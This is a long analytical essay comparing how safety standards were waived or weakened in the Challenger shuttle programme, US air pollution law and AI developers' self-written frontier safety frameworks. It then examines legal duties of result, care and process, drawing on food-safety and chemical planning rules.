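On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the primary O-rings by 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the reviews before the next flight. When erosion reappeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inches and reported a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The engineers had at first expected no erosion, but now they accepted any amount up to a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5.5 percent.

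One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast opened holes in the putty, which focused hot gas into jets that cut into the rings during launch. When technicians tested the joint between the casing and the nozzle at 50 pounds, 12 percent of flights showed damage or leaking gas there. The figure rose to 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Managers at both organisations knew of the connection, but they wanted proof before launch that the rings could seal.

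The physicist Richard Feynman criticised officials' reasoning about the erosion in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had noted that gas burned a third of the way to the centre of a ring on a flight in January 1985. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut all the way to the centre, they claimed a safety factor of three.

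Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load so that it can survive an unexpected load or a flaw in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either. Any erosion was a sign of something the designers had not foreseen. Since nobody could say why it was worse on some flights than on others, the next flight might have done three times the damage.

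The calculation behind the limits gave little protection against this. It relied on a formula fitted to data from a similar material, and some data points were twice the predicted value. With an error of that size, a predicted 0.090 inches would really be 0.180 inches, far beyond what the tests had covered.

Feynman found that NASA had also gradually loosened the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA had apparently started from the civil aviation practice of certifying an engine for half the time that two test engines had run without failure. Any crack in a turbine blade apparently counted as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. It also argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

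He objected that NASA had relaxed the rule before it had thoroughly tested materials and well-established models. He did not rule out such a change, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. The aviation authorities were considering allowing for this themselves, but only where both conditions were met.

### A constraint that stopped no launches

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090, and had never sealed. Gas had gone past it and eroded the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the limit applied only if the first ring sealed, so the calculation had not covered this case.

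Mulloy responded in July by placing a "launch constraint" on the boosters. NASA's rules required such a problem to remain a constraint until engineers had solved it or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He believed the stronger leak check would catch a ring that could not seal. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at each review, which meant presenting data showing that the damage was still within NASA's experience.

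The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Marshall had put none on the joints between casing segments, and the failure of one of those joints destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for the nozzle, he should at least have suspected it for the other joints. He answered that those joints had already been getting the stronger leak check.

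In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol proposed closing the erosion problem, although it was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 staff mistakenly marked the problem closed. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on record.

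The night before the launch was very cold. Tests in 1985 had shown that a ring squeezed and released at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, while at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The joints were at about 31°F at launch.

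That night the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings and had seen no clear pattern. If they had included the flights without damage, they would have seen that the joints between segments were damaged on only three of twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

### Bad communication or normal practice

The Commission blamed poor communication for much of this. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint, its six waivers or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that the responsible managers at Thiokol and Marshall either knew the joints were hazardous or ought to have known. It also described an agency short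 of money and under heavy pressure to launch on time.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) looks back on nine years of research into the same records. She had chosen Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, but dropped that hypothesis when she found that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's procedures. A waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review, and the phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared on the charts for every part of the shuttle.

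She called this pattern the normalization of deviance. Engineers noticed something unexpected, analysed it, and set a limit within which they considered it safe. The shuttle came back, and the limit became the starting point for judging the next surprise. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it, but by the end NASA was accepting damage it would have rejected at the start.

Schedule pressure is also part of her explanation, but she argues that engineers and managers had absorbed it, not that it led them to break rules knowingly. A booster manager told her that he had spent more time on parachutes than on joints because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

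Engineers had mostly not objected to the earlier flights, which suggests that managers did not simply gamble against their advice. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had also prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Vaughan adds that 15 working engineers joined the discussion the night before the launch, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed it. In August 1985 NASA headquarters received a full briefing on the erosion, with the advice that it was safe to continue, and the flights went on, so better communication might not have been enough to prevent the accident.

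Other evidence counts against Vaughan. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of programme management, and it did not, so at least one important step broke the rules. Vaughan reads Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" in July 1985 as routine, because the word was an official category for the effects of a failure. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not sound like bureaucratic language. Boisjoly objected to her account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

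The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's broader argument. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and Vaughan describes how NASA misread those warnings much as it had misread the ones before Challenger. The investigation board's findings were similar to those on Challenger, but they are not independent confirmation because Vaughan wrote a chapter of the board's report. Most likely, NASA's engineers and managers sincerely believed Challenger's booster joints were safe enough, and Marshall's failure to report the constraint removed one of the last chances for someone else to disagree.

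### When the same office sets and waives the rule

NASA probably needed some power to waive the rule. The shuttle had about 60,000 components, and more than 700 of them were in the same critical category as the booster joint. If NASA had insisted on a backup for each of those, the shuttle might never have flown. But when hundreds of parts need waivers, people can no longer use the waivers to identify which part is about to fail.

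A carmaker that wanted extra time in 1973 had to persuade the EPA, and environmental groups could take the EPA to court. Mulloy didn't have to persuade anyone, because he imposed the constraint himself, decided what would satisfy it and judged whether the evidence was good enough. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. AI developers that write and revise their own safety frameworks have a similar combination of powers.

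The burden of proof also shifted. NASA originally had to show that the joint would survive a failure, but after years of successful flights, anyone who wanted to stop flying had to show that it would not. The booster project's chief engineer told Vaughan that, because a redesign cost money and time, anyone who wanted one had to prove the existing design was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers faced this burden the night before the launch, with few cold flights to draw on and only hours to prepare.

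Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme where standards had not slipped. After the programmers had checked the flight software, a separate group tested it again as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. The testers had found only about six such errors in the programme's history. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the testing because it was expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

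## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, the standard changed when it was in effect or about to be, and someone was unable or unwilling to meet it.

| Case | Who set the standard | Who could change it | Why it seemed unmeetable | How it changed | Announced? | Risk or pollution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fear of falling behind rivals; safety hard to demonstrate | Redefined, narrowed, turned partly into a process duty, made to depend on rivals | Yes, with a changelog | Unknown |
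| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | No agreed way to show that safeguards suffice | Redefined, narrowed, made to depend on rivals | In 2025, yes; in 2026, through blog posts without a new framework | Unknown |
| Seoul commitments and three frameworks | The companies, each choosing its own limit | Each company | It was meetable, because a company could move its limit | Redefined; at Google DeepMind, made to depend partly on rivals | Yes, though Meta's announcement left out the change from "Stop" | Unknown |
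| AI laws | Legislatures | Legislatures and governors | Early Californian drafts required impossible tests; European technical standards were late | Turned into a process duty in California and New York; postponed in Europe | Yes | Unknown |
| Car emission limits | Congress | Congress; the EPA for a year at a time | Too little time; for nitrogen oxides, no good technology | Postponed; nitrogen oxide limit loosened | Yes, after hearings | New cars became far cleaner, years late |
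| Toxic air pollutants | Congress and the EPA | Congress and the EPA; the President by exemption | No known safe dose; later, a claimed lack of technology | Redefined in 1990; waived from 2025 | Yes, with little explanation of the waivers | Large cuts where the EPA set limits; 202 plants exempt by October 2026 |
| Shuttle booster seals | NASA | NASA | The existing joint had no reliable backup | Waived; acceptable damage redefined | Only inside NASA, and not to everyone who approved launches | Challenger broke apart, killing seven |

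The standards were often relaxed or postponed just before they had to be met. NASA waived its rule on backups a week before a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to comply, and the European Union postponed its high-risk duties six days before the deadline. This timing looks suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation, because nobody knows everything a promise will require until its date is close. OpenAI is an exception, because it rewrote its framework 16 months before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

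The provisions that were dropped or not used were usually the ones that could have stopped an activity altogether. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and New York removed its bar on release. The EPA avoided listing pollutants when a listing might close an industry, and Ruckelshaus would not make a finding that might close Chrysler. Expensive requirements that let work continue, such as catalysts on cars and Anthropic's biological filters, often lasted longer. But the standard came under pressure in all seven cases, so they can't show how often strict standards survive.

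### Industrial pressure

The evidence for industrial pressure is strongest in the car case, where executives publicly predicted a shutdown and a court weighed the jobs at stake. The threat of job losses also worked on a smaller scale. Bernstein's review, *Regulation and the Courts* (1984), summarises a 1983 book by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick on six issues under the Clean Air Act. The federal appeals court in Washington often expanded the EPA's programmes, but the EPA had to sue individual polluters in local district courts, where judges worried more about unemployment and examined the cost of compliance in detail. Companies learned that delaying and resisting often cost less than obeying. Bernstein accepted most of this but thought Congress deserved more of the blame than Melnick gave it.

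AI developers say they will lose their position to less careful rivals, and rarely threaten to shut down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements are good evidence of the reason Anthropic gave, but weaker evidence that it had no choice, since both Anthropic and OpenAI later paused some work voluntarily. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy. Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's promises about future models more than its existing protections.

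But industries are rarely united. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) draws on Robert Leone's work to explain why some companies benefit from regulation. Suppose a rule raises the market price of a product by $100, and compliance costs one company $60 per unit and another $130. The first gains $40 per unit and the second loses $30, so the first has a reason to defend the rule. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want the government to enforce the rule against those that have not.

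When some regulation looks certain, a company may support the version that costs it least. Melnick reports that in 1990 chemical companies apparently preferred technology-based limits to stricter limits on exposure. Anthropic's request in July 2024 that California settle for published safety plans can be read similarly, but Anthropic also asked for liability when a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, which a company seeking only the cheapest rule would be very unlikely to do.

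Regulators also depend on industry for facts about what is feasible. In the car case, carmakers and their suppliers produced most of the test results. The EPA could check the carmakers' claims partly because catalyst suppliers lost sales whenever it granted a delay, and so had the opposite interest. *Defending Overstatement* (Giovinazzo, 2006) quotes a House committee's view that deadlines encourage independent researchers and vendors, as well as polluters, to look for solutions. Outside evaluators such as METR can do some of the same checking for AI, but they need the developer's permission to see the evidence and may have to leave the most informative parts out of their reports.

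### Energy, national security and China

Geopolitical arguments tended to appear after an industry's first argument had failed. By the time the oil embargo began in October 1973, the EPA's acting head had already said that carmakers could meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits. The embargo was a real emergency, but the carmakers' argument about fuel was weak, and it gave them a new reason to ask for what they already wanted.

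The toxic air exemptions followed a similar course. Officials and courts had mostly rejected the chemical industry's complaints about the 2024 rules before the President exempted 70 chemical plants, citing national security and saying the technology to comply was unavailable. There is strong evidence that the exemptions saved companies money, but much less evidence that national security required them.

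The argument that restraint would let China take the lead is less evident in these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their competitor clauses to cover any rival developer, and Google DeepMind's argument about marginal risk also applies to comparable models wherever they come from. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments. Competition with China may still have influenced the companies and governments involved, but their stated reasons for changing these standards do not establish how much.

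The China argument also holds only if a Chinese competitor is close enough to overtake, the proposed delay is long enough to let it do so, and the competitor's lead would be more dangerous than giving up the safeguards. Each of these could be true, but a developer or government that wants to relax a standard for this reason should have to defend all three.

For model weight security, the same concern supports a stricter standard. A country that fears losing its lead has a strong reason to want SL4 or SL5 protection against state hackers. If a company neglects security to save time, the rival it is trying to stay ahead of may steal its model.

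### Pressure on assessors

Reporting that a model or a pollutant has crossed a threshold may cause a shutdown, a pause or years of extra work. The clearest evidence that this discourages reporting comes from the EPA, which listed only eight toxic pollutants during the period when each listing might close an industry. Congress listed more than 100 when it took over the task in 1990.

The AI evidence is more ambiguous. Karnofsky claims that Anthropic's old rules encouraged the company to conclude that dangerous abilities were absent. He is an insider, but he was defending the decision to replace those rules. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical only on the day it declared its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic removed the rule that would have required stronger safeguards before it continued, and later acknowledged that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. At NASA, Mulloy imposed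 a launch constraint that he could waive himself.

In all three organisations, people reported a serious problem when doing so did not force them to stop. We would expect this if assessors were under pressure, but the evidence of danger was also growing in each case, and that alone could explain the timing. METR's review is a better test because METR did not have to bear the consequences of a positive finding. METR was more willing to believe that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold than the company was, but this is weak evidence of bias because it is one disagreement over a difficult judgement.

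Pressure can also push companies to admit danger. Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Fear of those penalties may have made understating the danger seem riskier than admitting it, although Anthropic gave other reasons for its conclusion.

### Slippage

The legal scholar Daniel Farber uses the word "slippage" for the gap between environmental law on the books and what happens in practice. As Grodsky (2003) explains in *The Paradox of (Eco)Pragmatism*, Farber distinguishes two forms. Negative slippage includes missed deadlines, lax enforcement and companies that disobey the law. Affirmative slippage occurs when regulators work out an alternative to what the law requires, for example by negotiating an agreement with a company. Farber describes statutes as "opening gambits" in long negotiations.

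Negative slippage is common even when a standard is achievable. *The Road to Improved Compliance* (Farber, 2016) reports that the EPA found serious violations of water pollution rules at about 45 percent of smaller facilities. In 1990, Congress gave the EPA until 2000 to write standards for toxic air pollutants. Earthjustice's *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* reports that the agency had done only half the job by the deadline, leaving hundreds of major sources uncontrolled. Yeatman (2014), in the *Appalachian Natural Resources Law Journal*, blames Congress for giving the EPA more duties than it would fund. If that is right, an agency can miss a deadline even when every task is feasible.

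Affirmative slippage can improve on a law that does not work. In Legal Planet's *The Implementation Gap*, Farber gives the example of the Clean Water Act, whose original provision on toxic chemicals proved unworkable. The EPA agreed to a more practical approach in a court settlement, and Congress later wrote it into the law. The EPA also set a technology-based limit for vinyl chloride before Congress adopted a similar system for toxic air pollutants in 1990.

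Congress can also allow exceptions to a strict law but make them hard to get. Grodsky describes how the Supreme Court, in a case about a small fish called the snail darter, found that the Endangered Species Act of 1973 allowed no exceptions. Congress responded in 1978 by creating a committee that can exempt a project only if at least five members vote to do so. They must find on the record that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other options, and they must order measures to limit the harm. By contrast, the President's exemptions from toxic air standards required no vote and came with little explanation.

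A lowered standard is harder to notice when the company that must meet it also wrote it. A carmaker that could not meet a federal limit had to ask for relief or break the law, but an AI developer can rewrite its own rule to match what it does. Anthropic finished an evaluation three days late and then doubled the permitted interval. OpenAI, according to a critic, ignored its promise of independent audits and then replaced it with a weaker promise. Counting only violations of the current text would miss both changes.

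In *The Negotiable Implementation of Environmental Law*, Owen (2024) warns against reducing the subject to a choice between rigid commands and slippage. Regulators and companies may have to negotiate how a general rule applies to a particular plant, and this need not be a failure. AI developers and evaluators will also have to work out what general safeguards mean for a particular model. Observers can tell whether the resulting agreement weakened the rule only if they can compare the two.

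### Why legislators set deadlines they expect to be missed

Melnick argues that unrealistic deadlines can be politically useful, writing that "the more unrealistic the deadline, the surer the opportunity for inquisitorial oversight hearings." When one party controls Congress and the other the White House, legislators can take credit for a strict law and then attack the administration for failing to carry it out.

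He sees the 1970 Clean Air Act as the clearest example of parties bidding against each other. President Nixon proposed national air quality standards, partly to outdo Senator Muskie, a likely rival in the next election. Muskie replied with a stricter bill that included the 90 percent cut in car emissions. Nixon signed it, but his administration pressed the EPA to go slowly, and Congress held hearings to complain. Over the next two decades, congressional committees called in EPA officials 50 to 100 times a year.

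Courts may have added to the problem. Melnick found that court decisions encouraged legislators and officials to set goals without considering how to achieve them, according to Brookings' summary of his book, *Regulation and the Courts*, which it published.

Giovinazzo accepts that politics mattered but gives Congress more credit. He argues that Congress deliberately asked for more than the EPA could deliver because it expected companies to resist and wanted to strengthen the agency's position. The outcome fits both explanations. States were supposed to meet the first national air quality standards by the mid-1970s, but Congress extended the deadlines in 1977 and again in 1990. In 2002, 146 million Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one standard. The air might have been worse with looser deadlines, though, so the missed deadlines don't prove that the law achieved nothing.

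Melnick's argument applies less well to AI developers' own frameworks, because a legislator can blame an agency for missing a deadline, while a company that breaks its own promise is mainly to blame itself. The company can still gain credit for making the promise and then change the text before it faces the consequences. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not follow the sirens' song. Anthropic could always amend its own policy, so it was never bound in that way.

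### Limits of the comparison

Regulators could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile. They still disagreed about whether a new catalyst would last 50,000 miles, but further tests answered much of that question within a year of the EPA's first refusal. No comparable test can measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can measure some of its abilities and look for failures in its safeguards, but they must judge how likely those failures are to cause a catastrophe. A newer model may also be in use before they finish.

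The shuttle is a better comparison here because a small risk of disaster can go unnoticed during a run of successes. NASA completed 24 shuttle flights before it lost Challenger. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 100 on each flight, NASA would have had a 79 percent chance of completing all of them safely. Even at 1 in 25, the chance would have been 38 percent. Years without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the risk is low, particularly if each new model differs from the last.

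Pollution also did its harm gradually. Regulators could roughly estimate how much dirty air a year's delay in the car limits would add, and Congress could tighten the limits later. Judge Leventhal relied on this when he decided that one more year would do relatively little damage. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to tighten the rules afterward. If an AI system posed a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, a six-year delay in controlling it, as long as the delay to the carbon monoxide limit, would carry a total risk of about 11 percent. The true risk may be much smaller, but a regulator cannot assume that harm from delay will arrive slowly enough to correct.

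AI developers write many of their own rules, so the shuttle is the closer parallel for frontier safety frameworks, while the car limits are more useful for thinking about AI laws. But NASA did not fear that a less careful competitor would launch its own shuttle if NASA grounded the fleet. AI developers can change their own rules, as NASA could, and also fear losing business, as the carmakers did, so neither older case shows what happens when both conditions are present.

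## What is gained and lost when a duty to achieve safety becomes a duty to follow a process

New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, and Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with regular Risk Reports. Both changes left duties that were easier to meet. How much protection people lost depends on what outsiders can still challenge. Lawyers and safety regulators have worked with such duties for decades, including several kinds that require more than filing a document but less than guaranteeing a result.

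### Results, efforts and documents

An obligation of result requires a party to bring about a stated outcome, while an obligation of means requires it to make a proper effort. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for international contracts, illustrates the difference with two distributors. The first promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. It has broken its contract however hard it tried, unless an event beyond its control excuses it. The second promises its "best efforts" to expand sales, and breaks that promise only if it does less than a reasonable distributor would do in its position. A specialist firm chosen for its expertise must do more than an ordinary one.

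Under the UNIDROIT Principles, when a contract doesn't make clear whether a party must achieve a result or only make a diligent effort, the answer partly depends on how risky the task is. A space agency whose past launches failed 22 percent of the time cannot be expected to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, so it owes only the diligence that such launches require. An AI developer could ask for the same leniency, since nobody can guarantee that a frontier model is harmless. But the satellite's owner agreed to the launch and could negotiate the price, while people injured through misuse of a model would have made no such agreement. The difficulty of the task is therefore a weaker excuse in public safety law than in a contract.

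A duty to publish a plan is in one way closer to an obligation of result, though it looks like an obligation of conduct. The International Court of Justice used both categories in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. According to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all means at its disposal to achieve the objective. The law firm's example of an obligation of result is the duty to adopt national policies and take corresponding measures. A state can adopt a policy without achieving its purpose.

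A developer that must publish a safety framework violates that duty if it doesn't publish one, even if its intentions are good. But if the law requires only the document, a regulator cannot object that the effort behind it was poor. Replacing a required result with a required document therefore gives up more than replacing it with a duty of care, which would allow that objection.

### What a regulator has to prove

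| Duty | What the regulator must show | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risk below a stated level | The risk was higher | The estimate is wrong |
| Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | The company left a risk that it could have reduced | Removing it would have cost grossly more than it was worth, which the company must prove |
| Take reasonable care | A reasonable company would have done more | The extra precautions were not worth their cost |
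| Use the best available technique | The company's equipment or results fall short of the best in use | The technique is not available for this kind of plant |
| Publish and follow a plan | The plan is missing, incomplete or false, or the company departed from it | It amended the plan first |

The second duty in the table is the basis of British safety law, and its best-known test comes from a court case about a mining accident. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a stretch of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive. His widow sued, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the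 roof and sides secure, which the owner could escape only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and show that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

The *Edwards* test can require more than ordinary care. Suppose a safeguard would cost $80 million and prevent an expected loss of $50 million. If a court simply compared the two figures, it would probably not find a developer careless for leaving the safeguard out. Under the *Edwards* test, the developer would probably have to install it, because a cost 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but its inspectors accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk grows.

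When deciding whether a precaution is required, HSE also disregards whether the company can afford it and whether the project is financially viable. A practice may be inadequate even if everyone in the industry follows it. A company may relax its precautions when circumstances change only if the remaining risk is still as low as is reasonably practicable. AI developers that amend their own frameworks don't have to pass a comparable outside test.

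However, the British duty does not always let the regulator stop an activity. HSE can reject a company's safety case or prevent further work if a safer design is reasonably practicable. But HSE says it could not reject a design to stop a business from proceeding if the business had no other way to achieve its essential purpose. It expects such cases to be rare. A frontier developer would argue that it is one of these cases, because it cannot sell frontier AI without building it.

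*Edwards* also has limits as a precedent. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that it was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE still treats *Edwards* as the key case and quotes the passage that puts the burden of proof on the defendant. That burden matters for AI because the developer usually has most of the evidence.

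A duty to use the best available technique is usually easier to enforce than a duty to achieve safety, because an inspector can see whether a plant has installed a filter or compare its emissions with those of cleaner plants. Congress relied on such comparisons in its 1990 limits on toxic air pollutants, and backed them with a health standard in case the best technique was not safe enough. But a rule that names a particular technique gives companies little reason to invent a better one, and in AI that technique might be obsolete before the rule took effect.

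### One limit in three wordings

Suppose a law sets a 1 percent limit on the chance that a model will enable a mass-casualty attack within a year. If a developer writes a plan for managing that risk and follows it exactly, whether it has complied with the law depends on how the law is worded.

| Wording | The model still causes harm | The developer cannot show that risk is below X |
|---|---|---|
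| "Risk must be below X" | Breach if the risk was in fact 1 percent or more; following the plan is no defence | Breach if the developer bears the burden of proof; if the regulator bears it, probably none |
| "Take reasonable care to keep risk below X" | Breach if a careful developer would have done more | Breach if a careful developer would have tested further, restricted the release or waited |
| "Publish and follow a plan for managing risk" | No breach | No breach, unless the plan promised that the developer would show it |

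Even under the first wording, an attack would be strong evidence of a breach but not proof, because an event with a probability of 0.5 percent sometimes happens. If a court had thought the true risk was equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 5 percent, an attack should raise its confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 91 percent. But a regulator would get this evidence only after failing to prevent the attack.

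Before any harm occurs, the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. If the best estimates of the risk range from 0.2 to 4 percent, a developer that must prove the risk is below 1 percent cannot release the model, but a regulator that must prove the risk is higher cannot stop the release. When nobody can measure the risk well, the same limit can therefore ban every model or none, and a legislature that sets a limit without assigning the burden of proof leaves open whether developers can release these models.

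The second wording leaves unclear whether holding back the model counts as a precaution. If it does, a developer that cannot reduce a serious risk may have to wait, and the duty of care works much like a ban on release. If reasonable care covers only how a developer releases a model, the developer can comply while the risk stays at 4 percent. A legislature could settle this by stating that some risks are too high to accept even after every reasonable precaution, as SB 1047 did with its separate ban.

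The third wording is the weakest, but it eases the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to understate danger. A developer that cannot show whether the risk is below 1 percent can say so publicly without admitting a breach, although the law does not require anyone to act on that disclosure.

### When planning rules suit an industry

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A performance-based rule sets a result, a technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, and a management-based rule imposes a process duty, requiring the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

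Requiring a result works well if the government can measure results cheaply. Requiring a particular technology works well if companies use similar methods and their technology is stable. If results are hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly, requiring companies to plan for safety themselves may be the best option left, because they understand their own operations better than the government does. Coglianese and Lazer give food contamination as an example. Inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has been shipped, and no two processors work in quite the same way.

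Frontier AI has the same combination of problems. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, and although the leading developers use broadly similar methods, those methods change every few months. This is a good reason for a law to require plans, but it doesn't show that a plan should be the only requirement.

A company also needs a reason to look for hazards and then to control them. Coglianese and Lazer model these as two decisions, whether to make a plan and whether to carry it out. A company plans voluntarily if it expects the benefits of carrying out the plan to exceed the cost of making it. Otherwise it plans only if the government penalises it for not planning. Once the plan is ready, the company knows what each measure would cost, and it will carry out an unprofitable one only if the expected penalty for ignoring it exceeds the loss.

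Requiring a company to fix the hazards it finds can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected benefit is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million. The company now expects to lose $100,000, before counting the cost of planning, so it would rather not plan.

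The same reasoning applies to a dangerous-capability test. If the test costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a problem that would force a $50 million delay, a developer that runs it expects to lose $6 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the test unless the expected penalty for skipping it was larger than $6 million. If it ran the test and found the problem, it would ignore the problem unless the expected penalty for doing so exceeded $50 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far below both amounts, though a developer also has its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider.

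### What planning rules have achieved

The fullest evidence on enforcement comes from food safety rules the United States introduced in 1997 and 1998. Meat, poultry and fish processors had to identify where contamination could occur, set their own limits for each point, monitor each point and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer report that in 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant had not completed its analysis of hazards, on which the rest of its plan depended. The 47 were slightly less than 1 percent of the plants the department inspected, so they may not have been typical. But the department's inspectors were present at every plant and had missed much of this, because they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself.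 Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates fish, visited each processor only once a year. In about half of these visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector reviewed only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Coglianese and Lazer also note that a company gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice and that is expensive to fix. The plan is therefore least reliable about the dangers that only the company knows about.

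Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. The Department of Agriculture found that salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. The plans probably contributed. But the department also set limits on salmonella and *E. coli* and tested samples of meat against them. Because it combined a process duty with an outcome duty, the improvement does not show what the plans would have achieved alone.

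The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the planning rule to protect workers came about halfway through that period, in 1992, and the one to protect the public came in 1996.

A Massachusetts law is a purer test of a duty to follow a process. It requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use them and plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans or show them to the public. About 80 percent of surveyed plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Between 1990 and 1999, companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 percent and emissions fell by 87 percent. However, many other New England states without similar laws also did better than the national average on emissions.

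*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) evaluated laws of this kind using evidence from state pollution prevention programmes. Comparing plants across states can be more informative than observing that pollution fell in one state, because it can account for improvements that were happening everywhere. But states choose whether to pass such laws, and those that do may differ in other ways that also reduce pollution.

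Another difficulty is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. If a plant expects a check, it may report pollution it used to leave out, and its reported releases would rise even if its actual releases stayed the same. Research was also limited. As late as 2006, Coglianese and Nash could find relatively few empirical studies on the subject for *Management-Based Strategies*.

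### What makes a plan more than paperwork

The Massachusetts law worked partly because wasted chemicals cost money. Once a company had looked for ways to use less, it often wanted to adopt them. AI developers have some similar incentives. A stolen model may help a competitor, so a developer that studies its security has a commercial reason to fix many of the weaknesses it finds. It has much less reason to fix a flaw that would mainly hurt strangers, or to delay a profitable model because of a small chance of disaster. For those risks, a duty to plan is unlikely to change much unless someone can also make the developer take the steps the plan shows are necessary.

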